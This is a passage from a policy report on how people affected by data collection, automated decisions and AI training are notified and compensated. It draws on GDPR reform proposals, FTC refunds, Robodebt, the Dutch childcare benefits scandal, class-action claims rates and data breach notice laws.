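In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Of its proposals, the change to the definition of personal data could have reduced notice the most. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that, under this change, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means of re-identifying the people concerned. A developer holding forum posts without names might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to the posts, and that it didn't have to notify the people who wrote them, whether by letter or on a web page.

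The Commission's direct changes to information duties matter less for scraping because they mainly concern Article 13, which covers data people provide themselves. An organisation could skip the notice if its work was not data-intensive, its relationship with the person was clear and limited, and it had good reason to think the person already knew who it was and why it wanted the data. A local tradesman might qualify, but a company assembling a training set would struggle to. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, still listed the restriction of information duties among its objections to the package.

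The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to conditions that include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. At present, people who object have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners criticised the proposal as a "blanket permission" for AI training. EAIF replied that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. Both sides can be right, because an unconditional right is stronger than the present one but helps only people who know that their data are in the training set.

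None of this was law in early December 2026, so Articles 11 and 14 still applied unchanged. The national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they want to make AI training easier but keep the existing definition of personal data. The broadest exception to notice may therefore be dropped. The European Parliament has not settled its position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Swedish employers' confederation, reported that talks there had paused after a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP.

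A separate omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, is already in force. Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal on it on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The deal set the dates when Article 26(11) of the act starts to apply. That article requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions about them, but it does not change a scraper's duties under the GDPR.

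## The case for remedies that require no response

Direct notice and public notice both depend on people reading a message and acting on it. Most people do nothing, so a third group argues that relief should not require a response from them. A company can send money to everyone on its customer list. An employer can put rejected applications through a corrected system, much as a carmaker can fix a fault with a remote software update. A regulator can order a developer to delete a model.

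The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known attack on relying on information. They study mandated disclosure, rules that make companies, lenders and doctors give people information so that they can make good decisions. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* reviews the evidence and concludes that these rules fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm the people they should help. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) tells policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

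Their argument applies only partly to AI. Much of what they criticise is information that people get before a choice, such as the terms of a loan. A letter telling a rejected applicant that software ranked her comes after the decision and gives her a fact she could not have found for herself. Two replies in The Regulatory Review also challenged the argument. One accused the two professors of ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. The other argued that the underlying problem was weak regulation, which disclosure helped to hide. This second criticism supports the case for automatic remedies, because it also treats information as a poor substitute for protection.

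Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog make a related argument about data breaches in *Breached!* (2022). They think the law focuses too much on what happens after a breach, when thieves already have the data and the people notified can do little about it. They would have the law intervene earlier and hold accountable more of the organisations that make breaches likely, including makers of insecure software. The equivalent for AI would be to put less effort into telling applicants that a hiring tool misjudged them and more into making its supplier test it before anyone applies.

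### Sending money without a claim form

The most direct automatic remedy is to work out what each person on a list is owed and send it. The FTC does this with money it recovers from companies. Its orders usually require the company to hand over customers' names, contact details and spending. The agency checks the addresses against postal records and sends cheques or electronic payments. If a cheque comes back or nobody cashes it, the agency looks for a newer address and tries again.

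About two-thirds of people cash the refunds that the FTC sends them. In the 25 refund programmes that it closed in 2024, the FTC sent payments to 1,770,214 people, and 1,162,743 of them (65.7%) cashed at least one. The rate in individual cases ranged from 38% to 97%. The agency also reports 59% for payments it sent during 2024 using companies' lists, but people were still cashing those at the end of the year. It reports 81% for 17 cases that had finished their first round, but this is an average across cases, so small ones may count as much as large ones. The FTC reported similar rates in earlier years, with 72% for first-round cheques in the year to June 2017 and 67% for the year after.

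When the agency has no reliable list, it asks people to apply, and generally 5% to 50% of those who might be eligible do. In seven such cases in 2024, 81% of the people it paid had cashed their payments by the end of the year. At that rate, even if the agency approved every claim, only about 4% to 40% of potential claimants would get money. Some of the gap is probably due to poorer customer records rather than the application form.

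People who don't cash a refund cheque can sometimes be paid another way. After some drivers for Amazon's Flex delivery service didn't cash theirs, the FTC sent the money through Zelle, a payment service, and reached another 2,806 people. That raised the share of drivers paid from 90.3% to 92.3%. Across the refund programmes closed in 2024, administration cost an average of $5.79 per person and refunds averaged $127.58. Sending small sums is harder to justify, and the FTC generally doesn't post cheques for less than $10.

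One of these refunds involved AI training. The FTC had accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. In April 2024 the FTC sent 117,044 customers a total of $5.67 million, or about $48 each. By the end of the year, 68.5% of them had taken the money. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

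### When there is nobody to send a cheque to

A developer that scraped millions of pseudonymous posts has no contact list for the people who wrote them. One remedy that American courts use in class actions is cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The court approves gifts to charities whose work should benefit the people affected, because paying those people directly is impractical.

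*Frank v. Gaos*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2019, illustrates both the appeal of remedies that require no response and the problem with them. Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million over claims that it passed users' search terms to the websites they clicked on. The class had an estimated 129 million members. After fees and costs, about $5.3 million remained, or four cents per class member, and the lower courts approved giving it to six organisations for work on internet privacy. Objectors complained that the lawyers received over $2 million while class members received nothing, and that some of the six organisations already had ties to Google or to the lawyers. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue, and did not decide whether giving the money to the organisations was fair.

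Google later agreed to a $23 million settlement that paid people who filed claims. Even that would have been only 18 cents each if divided among 129 million people, so it could pay individuals a worthwhile sum only because most of them would never file. A claim form can therefore increase payments to the few who fill it in by giving nothing to everyone else.

Deletion orders require action from the company instead of the people affected. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used some of its customers' photographs to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and had kept photographs from closed accounts. In 2021 the agency ordered it to delete the photographs from closed accounts and any face recognition models it had built with users' photos or videos. Deleting the data alone would have left Everalbum with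 what the models had learned from it, which the legal scholar Tiffany Li calls an "algorithmic shadow" in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022).

The FTC applied the same remedy to a deployed system in December 2023. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. The agency barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any models made from them. The order protected future shoppers without anyone having to find past ones, but it provided no money to the people whom staff had wrongly accused.

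Deletion works best when most of the model's usefulness came from the unlawful data. If 1% of the training data was unlawful, a regulator would find it much harder to order the destruction of a model that cost a billion dollars, especially if millions of people used it.

Levies and collective licences would charge the developer and leave the model in place. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of devices that can copy music or films, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds to creators. Martin Senftleben's *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) proposes a similar levy on AI systems whose output can replace human work. The money would go to the societies' social and cultural funds, which can operate without anyone identifying whose books or songs a developer copied.

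With a collective licence, one organisation licenses many creators' works for a fee and shares out the money. In 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for such a licence for AI training. An extended licence also covers creators who have not joined, unless they opt out. Spain's government proposed one for AI in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after creators objected. In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's government proposed a compulsory version, under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to. Creators would receive royalties but could not refuse.

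These schemes pay creators in exchange for some or all of their power to refuse. If the money is meant for individuals, the collecting society still has to identify them. The Anthropic settlement raises the same difficulty over authors who filed no claim. Most people who write forum posts don't belong to a collecting society, and a levy for creators offers nothing to someone who only appears in a photograph.

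### Robodebt and the government's own files

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the largest test of refunds from official records. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency now called Services Australia used tax records to check the earnings that people on benefits had reported. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the agency spread each total evenly over the period it covered. Suppose a woman spent half the year on benefits with no income, then found a job and earned A$26,000. Averaging made her appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was out of work. If she couldn't explain the difference, the agency demanded repayment.

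Robodebt was automated but hardly AI, since it used simple arithmetic and did not learn from data. But it did remove a human check. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 high-risk files a year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021). The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

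The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It had everyone's files, but they did not record which debts came from averaging, so staff had to check each debt by hand. They started with records where the same fortnightly income appeared repeatedly, and had assessed 96% of the debts by the end of February 2020. The government announced refunds that May, and in July the agency began writing to the people it had found eligible. Current benefit recipients got the money in their usual bank account without doing anything. Former recipients first had to confirm their bank details online, and the agency followed up with them by letter, text and phone.

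By 26 October 2020, eleven months after the scheme ended, the agency had paid back A$697.1 million. Blue Mountains Gazette's *Centrelink chases thousands to repay debts* reported that this had gone to 402,000 people, 94% of those owed. The 402,000 probably includes people whose debts the agency cancelled without having collected anything, since it had collected money from only about 381,000. The agency was still looking for about 14,600 people, and some 3,300 of those eligible for refunds had died. Government senators later said 98% of refunds were complete, according to SBS News.

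Compensation for the harm came separately and more slowly. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million. After a public inquiry uncovered new documents, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. This time people had to register. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the agency sent notices by post, email, text or online inbox in November 2025. Only about 34.4% of the class registered.

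The refunds reached 94% and the new settlement 34%, though both involved many of the same people and the same agency. The comparison is imperfect because the class also included people who had received a Robodebt letter but could not be paid, and some others may have wanted nothing more to do with the matter. Beach called the registration rate neither impressive nor troubling. He thought wide publicity should have raised it, but that many class members plausibly struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

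For some of them, registration wasn't needed to prove anything. Anyone who repaid any part of a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without evidence, and the government supplies the data on who qualifies. Registration let people choose between that sum and an individual assessment, which may bring much more. It also kept the payments affordable. If all 381,000 people who had repaid money had qualified for A$1,750, the bill would have been A$667 million, well above the whole fund. Paying everyone automatically would have meant smaller payments or a more expensive settlement.

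### The Dutch parents who had to apply

Relief in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal depended on applications from the start. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, or reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

AI played a larger part here than in Robodebt, though it does not explain the whole scandal. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave reviewers no reason for a high score. But officials decided whether to stop an allowance, a harsh reading of the law determined how much parents had to repay, and investigations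 of entire childcare agencies caught many parents without using the model.

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. An early estimate had put the number affected at about 26,000, but nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by early 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them. A quick first check decided who received the €30,000. A full assessment of each family's losses followed, and some parents were still waiting for theirs in 2025. Because the scheme worked from applications rather than a fixed list, it has no contact rate to compare with Australia's, and the number of victims who never applied is unknown.

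The application form explains only part of the difference. Australia was refunding money that its own records showed it had taken, while the Netherlands was trying to compensate people for debts, lost homes and damaged family lives, which tax files do not record. Mistakes would also cost the Netherlands more because each payment was €30,000. Paying 30,000 applicants who did not qualify would cost €900 million. Australia faced the same difficulty when it moved from refunding Robodebt payments to compensating people for psychiatric injury and lost income. According to Services Australia, Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the new settlement, does not expect to start making individually assessed payments until mid-2028.

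A government or company can avoid some of the delay by immediately returning to everyone what its records show it took from them, and asking for claims only from people who lost more.

### Who decides, and who finds out

An automatic remedy gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the records. Services Australia's staff did not have to record why they classed a debt as averaged or not, and the agency estimated that it might miss between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts. Its guidance at first ruled out refunds for people who had challenged their debts at a tribunal without complete success. This rule affected around 1,400 people with averaged debts, who risked ending up worse off than if they had never appealed.

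Supporters can answer that a right of review would catch such mistakes, and that people filling in claim forms make mistakes too. Services Australia offered an online tool for questioning its decisions. But Manthorpe was concerned that the agency had not told him of any plans to write to the people it considered ineligible, many of whom might have heard about the refunds and still be waiting for news. He recommended telling them directly, with clear advice on how to seek a review. So an automatic scheme still needs some notice, mainly for the people it leaves out.

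People may also never learn what happened to them. A shopper followed around a store by Rite Aid's staff could easily have gone home without knowing that a false match was the reason. In Australia, the agency sent affected people no substantive direct message about its review for six months after the policy changed. In September 2020, it identified 5,833 people who had kept paying off averaged debts through private arrangements such as direct debits. But a payment can come with an explanation. Services Australia, for example, sent people a letter giving the amount of their refund. If the payment also ends someone's right to sue, *Mullane* requires an attempt to notify her anyway.

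Good records don't help if nobody acts on them. In a case unrelated to Robodebt, a procedural error with automatic deductions left Services Australia owing refunds to nearly 44,000 people. The agency began contacting them only in late October 2025, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*. The Robodebt refunds came after a test case, a class action and a Senate inquiry, all of which depended on people who knew about their debts and objected. A legal deadline for repayment could replace some of that pressure, but only once someone outside the agency knew it owed the money.

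## How many people respond to class-action notices

When a company can't simply post cheques, people usually have to file a claim to get their share of a settlement. Most don't file, and the proportion who do ranges from well under 1% to more than a third.

### Running a campaign

A settlement administrator, the firm that sends notices and processes claims, starts with the defendant's records. The Federal Judicial Center tells judges to look closely at any assertion that writing to people isn't feasible. A company shouldn't ignore a list because it is out of date or expensive to mail to. It may have a better excuse for not writing to people if it would take someone several years to find them by matching incomplete data against outside lists.

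Addresses go out of date quickly because 14–17% of Americans move each year, according to census figures cited by the Center. At 15% a year, nearly 40% of the people on a three-year-old list would have moved, or somewhat fewer if the same people keep moving. The administrator therefore checks the list against the postal service's change-of-address records, and sometimes commercial databases, before mailing the notices. When letters come back, it looks for newer addresses and mails them again. Some campaigns also send reminders, and many advertise to reach people missing from the list.

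The Center recommends leaving at least 30 days, and preferably 60 to 90, between the last notice and the deadline. The administrator runs a website and phone line, checks claims, and rejects those that don't qualify. Before the judge decides whether to approve the settlement, the lawyers report how many notices came back undelivered, how many valid claims arrived, and how many people opted out or objected. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they must also predict the claims rate from comparable settlements, according to the court's *Procedural Guidance for Class Action Settlements* (2018).

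### Claims rates in the FTC's sample

For its 2019 report, the FTC ordered seven large administrators to hand over data on their largest consumer settlements from 2013 to 2015, measured by the number of notices sent. Of the 149 settlements in the sample, 124 required claims and had usable figures. The median claims rate was 9%, excluding the eight settlements with rates above 100%. Rates varied widely, from 2% or less in a tenth of settlements to at least 34% in another tenth.

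The weighted mean of 4% gives more weight to settlements that notified more people. Suppose one settlement notifies 10,000 people and gets 2,000 claims, while another notifies 1,000,000 and gets 30,000. Their rates are 20% and 3%, but 3.2% of all the people notified filed a claim. An AI case involving millions of people would look more like the larger settlement, so 4% is probably a better guide to it than 9%.

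| Type of campaign | Settlements | Median claims rate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mailed packets | 55 | 16% | 10% |
| Mostly postcards | 22 | 7% | 6% |
| Mostly email | 26 | 2% | 3% |
| One round of notice | 101 | 8% | 4% |
| Two or more rounds | 15 | 17% | 9% |
| Direct notice only | 59 | 11% | 4% |
| Direct notice plus advertising | 49 | 8% | 6% |

A packet here means any mailed notice other than a postcard, and it usually contains a claim form. Failed deliveries explain little of the gap between methods, because the failure rates were similar, at 15% for emails and 12% for packets and postcards. Including a claim form may explain more. Postcards with a detachable claim form had a weighted mean response rate of 10%, the same as packets, while postcards without one had a rate of 5%.

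Adding advertisements made no clear difference to claims rates. Settlements that used them had a higher weighted mean rate but a lower median. This is disappointing for public notice, because the FTC's method of calculating claims rates inflates the rates for campaigns that advertise.

In the median settlement, administrators approved 93% of claims. Only one person in 10,000 opted out, and about three in a million objected. In the Polish Bisnode case, by comparison, nearly 2% of the people who were informed objected to the use of their business details. Opting out of a small consumer settlement usually gains someone only the right to bring a lawsuit that isn't worth bringing, so the low opt-out and objection rates are weak evidence of whether people think a settlement is fair.

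### Why some campaigns do better

The FTC used a regression to compare campaigns while holding other recorded differences constant, and email campaigns still had claims rates 7.3 percentage points lower than packet campaigns. But the FTC had no data on how badly people had been hurt, what they thought of the company or how good its records were, so switching from email to letters may not triple a company's claims. For example, a bank that posts packets to current account holders may get a high claims rate because those customers know the bank and remember the charge.

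In the same analysis, campaigns with two or more rounds of notice had rates 5.7 points higher. Reminders probably help, since they give people who forgot or missed the first message another chance. But the parties willing to pay for reminders may also have had better contact lists.

The weighted mean claims rate was 6% in settlements with median payments below $10 and only 7% in those above $200. This small difference doesn't show that people are indifferent to the amount. About a third of the notices gave no estimate of it, so many people couldn't have taken it into account. Claimants also often share a fixed fund, in which case a high response makes each payment smaller, and this could hide a tendency to claim larger sums. The amount did matter to people once they had a cheque. In settlements that paid people without requiring a claim, they cashed 39% of cheques when the typical payment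 was under $10 and 81% when it was between $50 and $100.

Demanding proof probably discourages people from filing claims. Claims rates were 27 points lower where forms asked for things like original receipts, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US agency, found that rates fell by nearly 90% when people had to supply documents, according to JD Supra's *FTC seeks information on class action*. But only 5% of the claim forms the FTC examined asked for proof that was this hard to supply, and about half asked only for basic contact details, so burdensome paperwork doesn't explain why rates are low in general.

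The FTC found no clear advantage for shorter forms or for forms that avoided the phrase "under penalty of perjury", although it could include only 51 settlements in that analysis. This complicates Public Citizen's argument that the claim form is the obstacle, as people still have to notice an easy form, believe it and get round to filling it in.

The wording of the notice was among the factors most strongly associated with claims rates. Rates were about 10 percentage points higher when notices prominently used words such as "money" or "refund" instead of phrases like "settlement benefits". Only 40% of notices did this, even though 94% of the settlements offered cash. Better-run campaigns may also write better notices, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

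### Getting an email opened and understood

The FTC's other study was an experiment, which makes it easier to separate cause from correlation. In January 2018, the FTC showed 8,000 members of an online panel a picture of an inbox with ten emails, including one about a $100 refund from an invented company, Sonoro Technologies. It randomly varied that email's sender and subject line, asked people which emails they would open, and then tested whether they understood what the refund email was about. People passed if they recognised that it concerned a settlement or refund and did not mistake it for an advertisement or a shipping confirmation.

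| Subject line | Would open it | Understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavin v. Sonoro Technologies Class Action Settlement | 27% | 48% |
| The same, with "$100 refund available" | 26% | 35% |
| Notice of Class Action Settlement | 39% | 45% |
| The same, with "$100 Refund Available" | 39% | 34% |
| Notice of Refund | 53% | 40% |
| The same, with "$100 Available" | 42% | 28% |

The subject line "Notice of Refund" attracted about twice as many people as the name of the lawsuit, but a smaller share of people understood it. If the people who opened each email understood its subject line as well as everyone else did, 21 of every 100 recipients would open the "Notice of Refund" email and understand its subject line, compared with 13 of every 100 for the lawsuit's name. The advantage could be larger, because people who open an email can learn from its text what the subject line didn't tell them.

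Mentioning the $100 made more people suspicious of the email. Among those who saw the amount, 34% said they wouldn't open the email and used words such as "scam" or "spam" to explain why, compared with 23% of those who didn't see it. People were slightly more willing to open an email from a federal court's address (41%) than one from Sonoro (37%).

The FTC then showed everyone the text of an email in one of three formats. Of those who saw a traditional, wordy notice, 57% understood what it was about, compared with 44% of those who saw a streamlined version. Only 44% of those who saw the streamlined version understood what to do next, compared with 39% for the traditional notice. A common mistake was thinking the refund would arrive automatically. The streamlined version also left out information that Rule 23 required, so a court could not have used it.

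These percentages are more useful for comparing emails than for predicting behaviour. The panel members were paid for their attention, and they only said what they would do. People who got real settlement emails opened far fewer of them. The FTC recommended repeating the test in real campaigns by randomly assigning class members different subject lines and comparing the claims that followed.

### High reach and few claims

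Courts often judge a notice campaign by the share of the class it reaches. The Federal Judicial Center's benchmark of 70–95% is for all methods combined, counting each person once. For example, if letters reach 60% of a class, and advertisements reach half the people who got a letter and half the people who didn't, the advertisements add half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 80%.

Reach is a convenient measure for a judge deciding whether a notice plan is a reasonable attempt to inform people, because experts can estimate it before the campaign starts. But it counts someone who scrolls past a banner the same as someone who reads a letter. JND Legal Administration's *Beyond Due Process* says many campaigns seem designed only to meet the legal threshold. JND sells notice campaigns and would benefit if courts demanded more, but the Center had already warned judges that inflated audience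 figures for internet advertising were common.

*Brooks v. Thomson Reuters* shows how much the number of people a notice reaches can differ from the number who respond. The plaintiffs said that Thomson Reuters' CLEAR product compiled "cradle-to-grave dossiers" on people (Daily Journal, *$27M Thomson Reuters software settlement approved*, 2025). The company agreed to pay $27.5 million over allegations that it had collected and sold Californians' information without their knowledge or consent (Bloomberg Law, *Thomson Reuters to Pay $27.5 Million Over Sale of Personal Data*, 2025).

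The administrator, Angeion, publicised the settlement through social media, banner advertisements, Google searches and a newspaper. It reported reaching 78.95% of its target audience an average of 3.2 times. By 16 December 2024, eleven days before the deadline, it expected to approve 125,000 to 150,000 claims, according to Mura, Fahringer and colleagues' *Joint Status Report Regarding Settlement Administration* (2024). That was 0.313% to 0.375% of a class of about 40 million. The lawyers had forecast 1% to 2.5%.

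The 79% reach figure may not be a share of the whole class. Angeion reported just over 73 million advertisement views, which at 3.2 views per person is about 23 million people, or 57% of the class. The newspaper may account for some of the difference, but the target audience was probably smaller than the class. If the notices did reach 79% of the class, fewer than one in 200 of the people reached filed a valid claim.

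Judge Edward Chen said he was disappointed that less than 1% of people had filed claims, Courthouse News reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still approved the settlement in February 2025. The lawyers had cited earlier settlements that judges approved with claim rates between 0.14% and 0.28%. They also noted that nobody had objected and only 60 people had opted out. Those low numbers are weak evidence of support because so few people responded.

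People whose writing or photographs end up in a scraped dataset are in much the same position as this class. They may never have dealt with the company or known that it had their data, so they have little reason to read an advertisement that names the company.

### Claims from bots

Response was low in *Brooks*, and Angeion's systems also blocked 21.6 million attempts by automated software to file claims. Another 709,785 claims got through, but by mid-December Angeion expected to approve only about a fifth of them.

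The false claims made the response to the campaign look better than it was. Two weeks before the original deadline of 6 December, Angeion had received about 400,000 claims, or 1% of the class, which was within the forecast. It then found that roughly 330,000 of them looked suspicious. Without those, the rate was below 0.2%. The lawyers got the deadline extended to 27 December, and Angeion bought more advertisements and hired a TikTok influencer. Another 274,000 claims arrived, and Angeion flagged more than 220,000 of them.

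Paying the false claims would have left less money for the people the settlement was for. Angeion's estimates imply that about $19.4 million was available for claimants, or $129 to $155 for each valid claim. Splitting that money among all 709,785 claims would have paid about $27 each. If the 21.6 million blocked attempts had also succeeded, each claim would have paid less than a dollar.

Fraud also makes a campaign more expensive. Angeion's expected bill rose 13%, from $484,119 to about $545,000. The lawyers attributed the increase to the longer claims period and extra publicity. Both were needed partly because fraud had hidden the shortage of real claims until late in the campaign. In December Angeion began requiring all claimants to confirm their payment choice with a code sent by text message. This is a sensible defence against bots, but it adds a step for honest claimants and could exclude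 people without a mobile phone.

A claim form is harder to keep simple without a list of class members. Administrators can't mail each member a code that ties the claim to that person, and anyone who sees an advertisement can claim to be in the class. Asking for more proof would stop some fraud, but the evidence on document requirements suggests that it would also stop many people with valid claims.

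### Facebook's 22%

The settlement over Facebook's face recognition in Illinois shows what a company can do when it has an account for nearly everyone affected. Facebook had scanned users' photos and stored templates of their faces to suggest whom to tag. An Illinois law requires companies to tell people and get their consent before collecting such data, and users alleged that Facebook had done neither. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million.

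The judge, James Donato, rejected the first version of the settlement partly because of how it planned to notify people. He later wrote that mailed notices and a newspaper advertisement "were not going to cut it in 2020". The new campaign combined emails, reminders and notifications inside Facebook, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Awards* (2021). When the lawyers learned that about 5.7 million emails had gone to Gmail spam folders, they worked with Google to fix the problem.

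The notifications inside Facebook reached 9.1 million users and had a click-through rate of 30%. In the four settlements for which the FTC had figures, recipients clicked a link in only 4% of the emails sent. The claim form asked for little, and claimants could choose from four payment methods. On a behavioural economist's advice, anyone leaving the website without claiming had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to other people.

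About 22% of the class filed claims, and each claimant was due at least $345. Donato compared the 22% with the FTC's range of 4% to 9%, but the FTC's rates are shares of the people notified, while Facebook's is a share of an estimated class of 6.9 million, as Biometric Update's *After final approval in 650M biometric data privacy suit Facebook seeks arbitration* reported. The administrator delivered emails to 10.3 million accounts, and more than 1.5 million people had filed claims by mid-December 2020, according to Armstrong in *Class Action Roundup*. Those claims equal about 15% of the accounts that received an email. This probably understates the response rate, since many of those accounts must have belonged to people outside the class, but it is still several times the FTC's 3% for email campaigns.

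It isn't known which part of the campaign raised the response rate. Facebook users knew the company, saw the notice in an app they already used, got reminders and had an easy form to fill in. *Brooks* also had an online form, but few of the other advantages. Repeating Facebook's campaign without the notifications, or without the reminders, would have shown how much each contributed. The settlement also helped people who didn't claim, because Facebook agreed to switch face recognition off by default and delete class members' stored templates unless they consented to keeping them.

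More recent rates are just as hard to compare. The 34.4% who registered in the 2026 Robodebt settlement is a share of people, while the 91.3% in the Anthropic book settlement is a share of works. The federal court in Northern California has tried to produce more consistent figures. In 2018 it became the first to make lawyers publish claims data after paying out a settlement, according to Ballard Spahr's *CA federal court becomes first to require class claims rate data be made public* (2018). *Preliminary Report on Class-Action Distributions in the Northern District of California* (Dodson, Walker and Prince, 2023) assessed the rule's first three years and recommended improvements.

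The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Post-Distribution Accounting Form* (2024) defines the claims rate as the number of claim forms submitted divided by the number of notices sent and not returned. This works well for letters and emails but badly for a campaign like *Brooks*, where nobody can count the advertisements that failed to arrive and most of the claims were probably fake. The form has a separate question about fraud, but lawyers who answer it fully can still report a claims rate that includes claims submitted by bots.

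## What data breach notices achieve

A data breach notice usually gives people a warning, some advice and perhaps a year of free credit monitoring, which alerts them to changes in their credit file, such as a new loan in their name. Unlike a settlement notice, it usually doesn't offer money for filling in a form. The company that lost the data generally knows whose data it was, so breaches show what direct notice can do when the people affected are easy to find.

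### What breach laws require

California's 2003 breach law was the first of its kind, and every US state now has one, according to *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023). California's current statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines personal information as either a name together with data such as a Social Security number, medical record or fingerprint, or a login with its password. A business that loses such information must notify people even if it expects no harm, according to *California*, a summary by the law firm DWT. Some other states require notice only when harm is likely.

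Since 1 January 2026, businesses have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify Californians, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). They can take longer if the police need them to, or if they are still working out the scope of the breach and securing their systems. The second exception could weaken the deadline considerably, because working out the scope is often the slow part.

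The notice must explain in plain language what happened, what information was involved, what the business is doing and what the reader can do. If the business was the source of a breach that exposed Social Security or driver's licence numbers, any identity theft services it offers must be free for at least 12 months.

HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the GDPR each set their own triggers and deadlines for breach notices. Both allow substitute notice, but on very different grounds.

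| | California | HIPAA | GDPR, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intruder acquired unencrypted personal information | A breach of unsecured health information | A breach likely to put people at high risk |
| Deadline for telling people | 30 days from discovery, with exceptions | No unreasonable delay, and 60 days at most | No undue delay, but no fixed number of days |
| Grounds for substitute notice | Cost above $250,000, more than 500,000 people, or too little contact information | Missing or outdated contact details | Disproportionate effort |
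| Form of substitute notice | Email where the business has addresses, a website notice for 30 days, and major statewide media | For fewer than 10 people, another written notice, a phone call or similar; for 10 or more, a home page notice for 90 days or major media, with a free phone line | A public communication or similar measure that informs people equally effectively |

California lets a business avoid mailing individual notices if doing so would cost too much or too many people are affected. At a dollar a letter, a business that would have to notify more than 250,000 people exceeds the $250,000 limit and doesn't have to mail any letters. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Eisen*, where it required letters to 2.25 million investors. California's substitute notice is still partly direct, because the business has to email everyone whose email address it holds.

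HIPAA is stricter because it allows substitute notice only for people whose contact details are missing or out of date (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). A hospital that loses a million records must still write to every patient it can reach. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* gives a 60-day limit for sending notice. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also tell the media (Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification to the media*, 2020).

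The GDPR sets no numbers for substitute notice, but Article 34 requires a public announcement to work as well as individual messages would, which few announcements are likely to do. Article 33 requires organisations to report a breach to their data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. As Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain, the authority can then order an organisation to tell the people affected if it wrongly judged the risk to them to be low. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. Regulators would have fewer chances to correct companies that play down breaches.

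### Who remembers being told

People are unaware of most breaches that expose their data. In *"Now I'm a Bit Angry"* (2021), Mayer, Zou and colleagues looked up 413 people's email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of known breaches, and showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed their information. Participants had not known about 74% of the breaches they were shown. Some of the breached companies may never have sent a notice, so the figure doesn't measure how many people received one and forgot it.

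The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015, and 26% recalled receiving at least one breach notice in the past year (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016, *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*). In a 2021 US government survey, the figure was 12% (NCJA, *Bureau of Justice Statistics releases identity theft data*). The surveys used different methods, and RAND's followed several very large breaches, so the lower figure doesn't show that companies were sending fewer notices.

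In RAND's survey, 65% of people with family incomes above $100,000 recalled ever receiving a notice, compared with 19% in the lowest income group. Richer people probably have more accounts that can be breached. But if poorer people are also harder to reach or less likely to read what arrives, a scheme that relies on notices will help them less.

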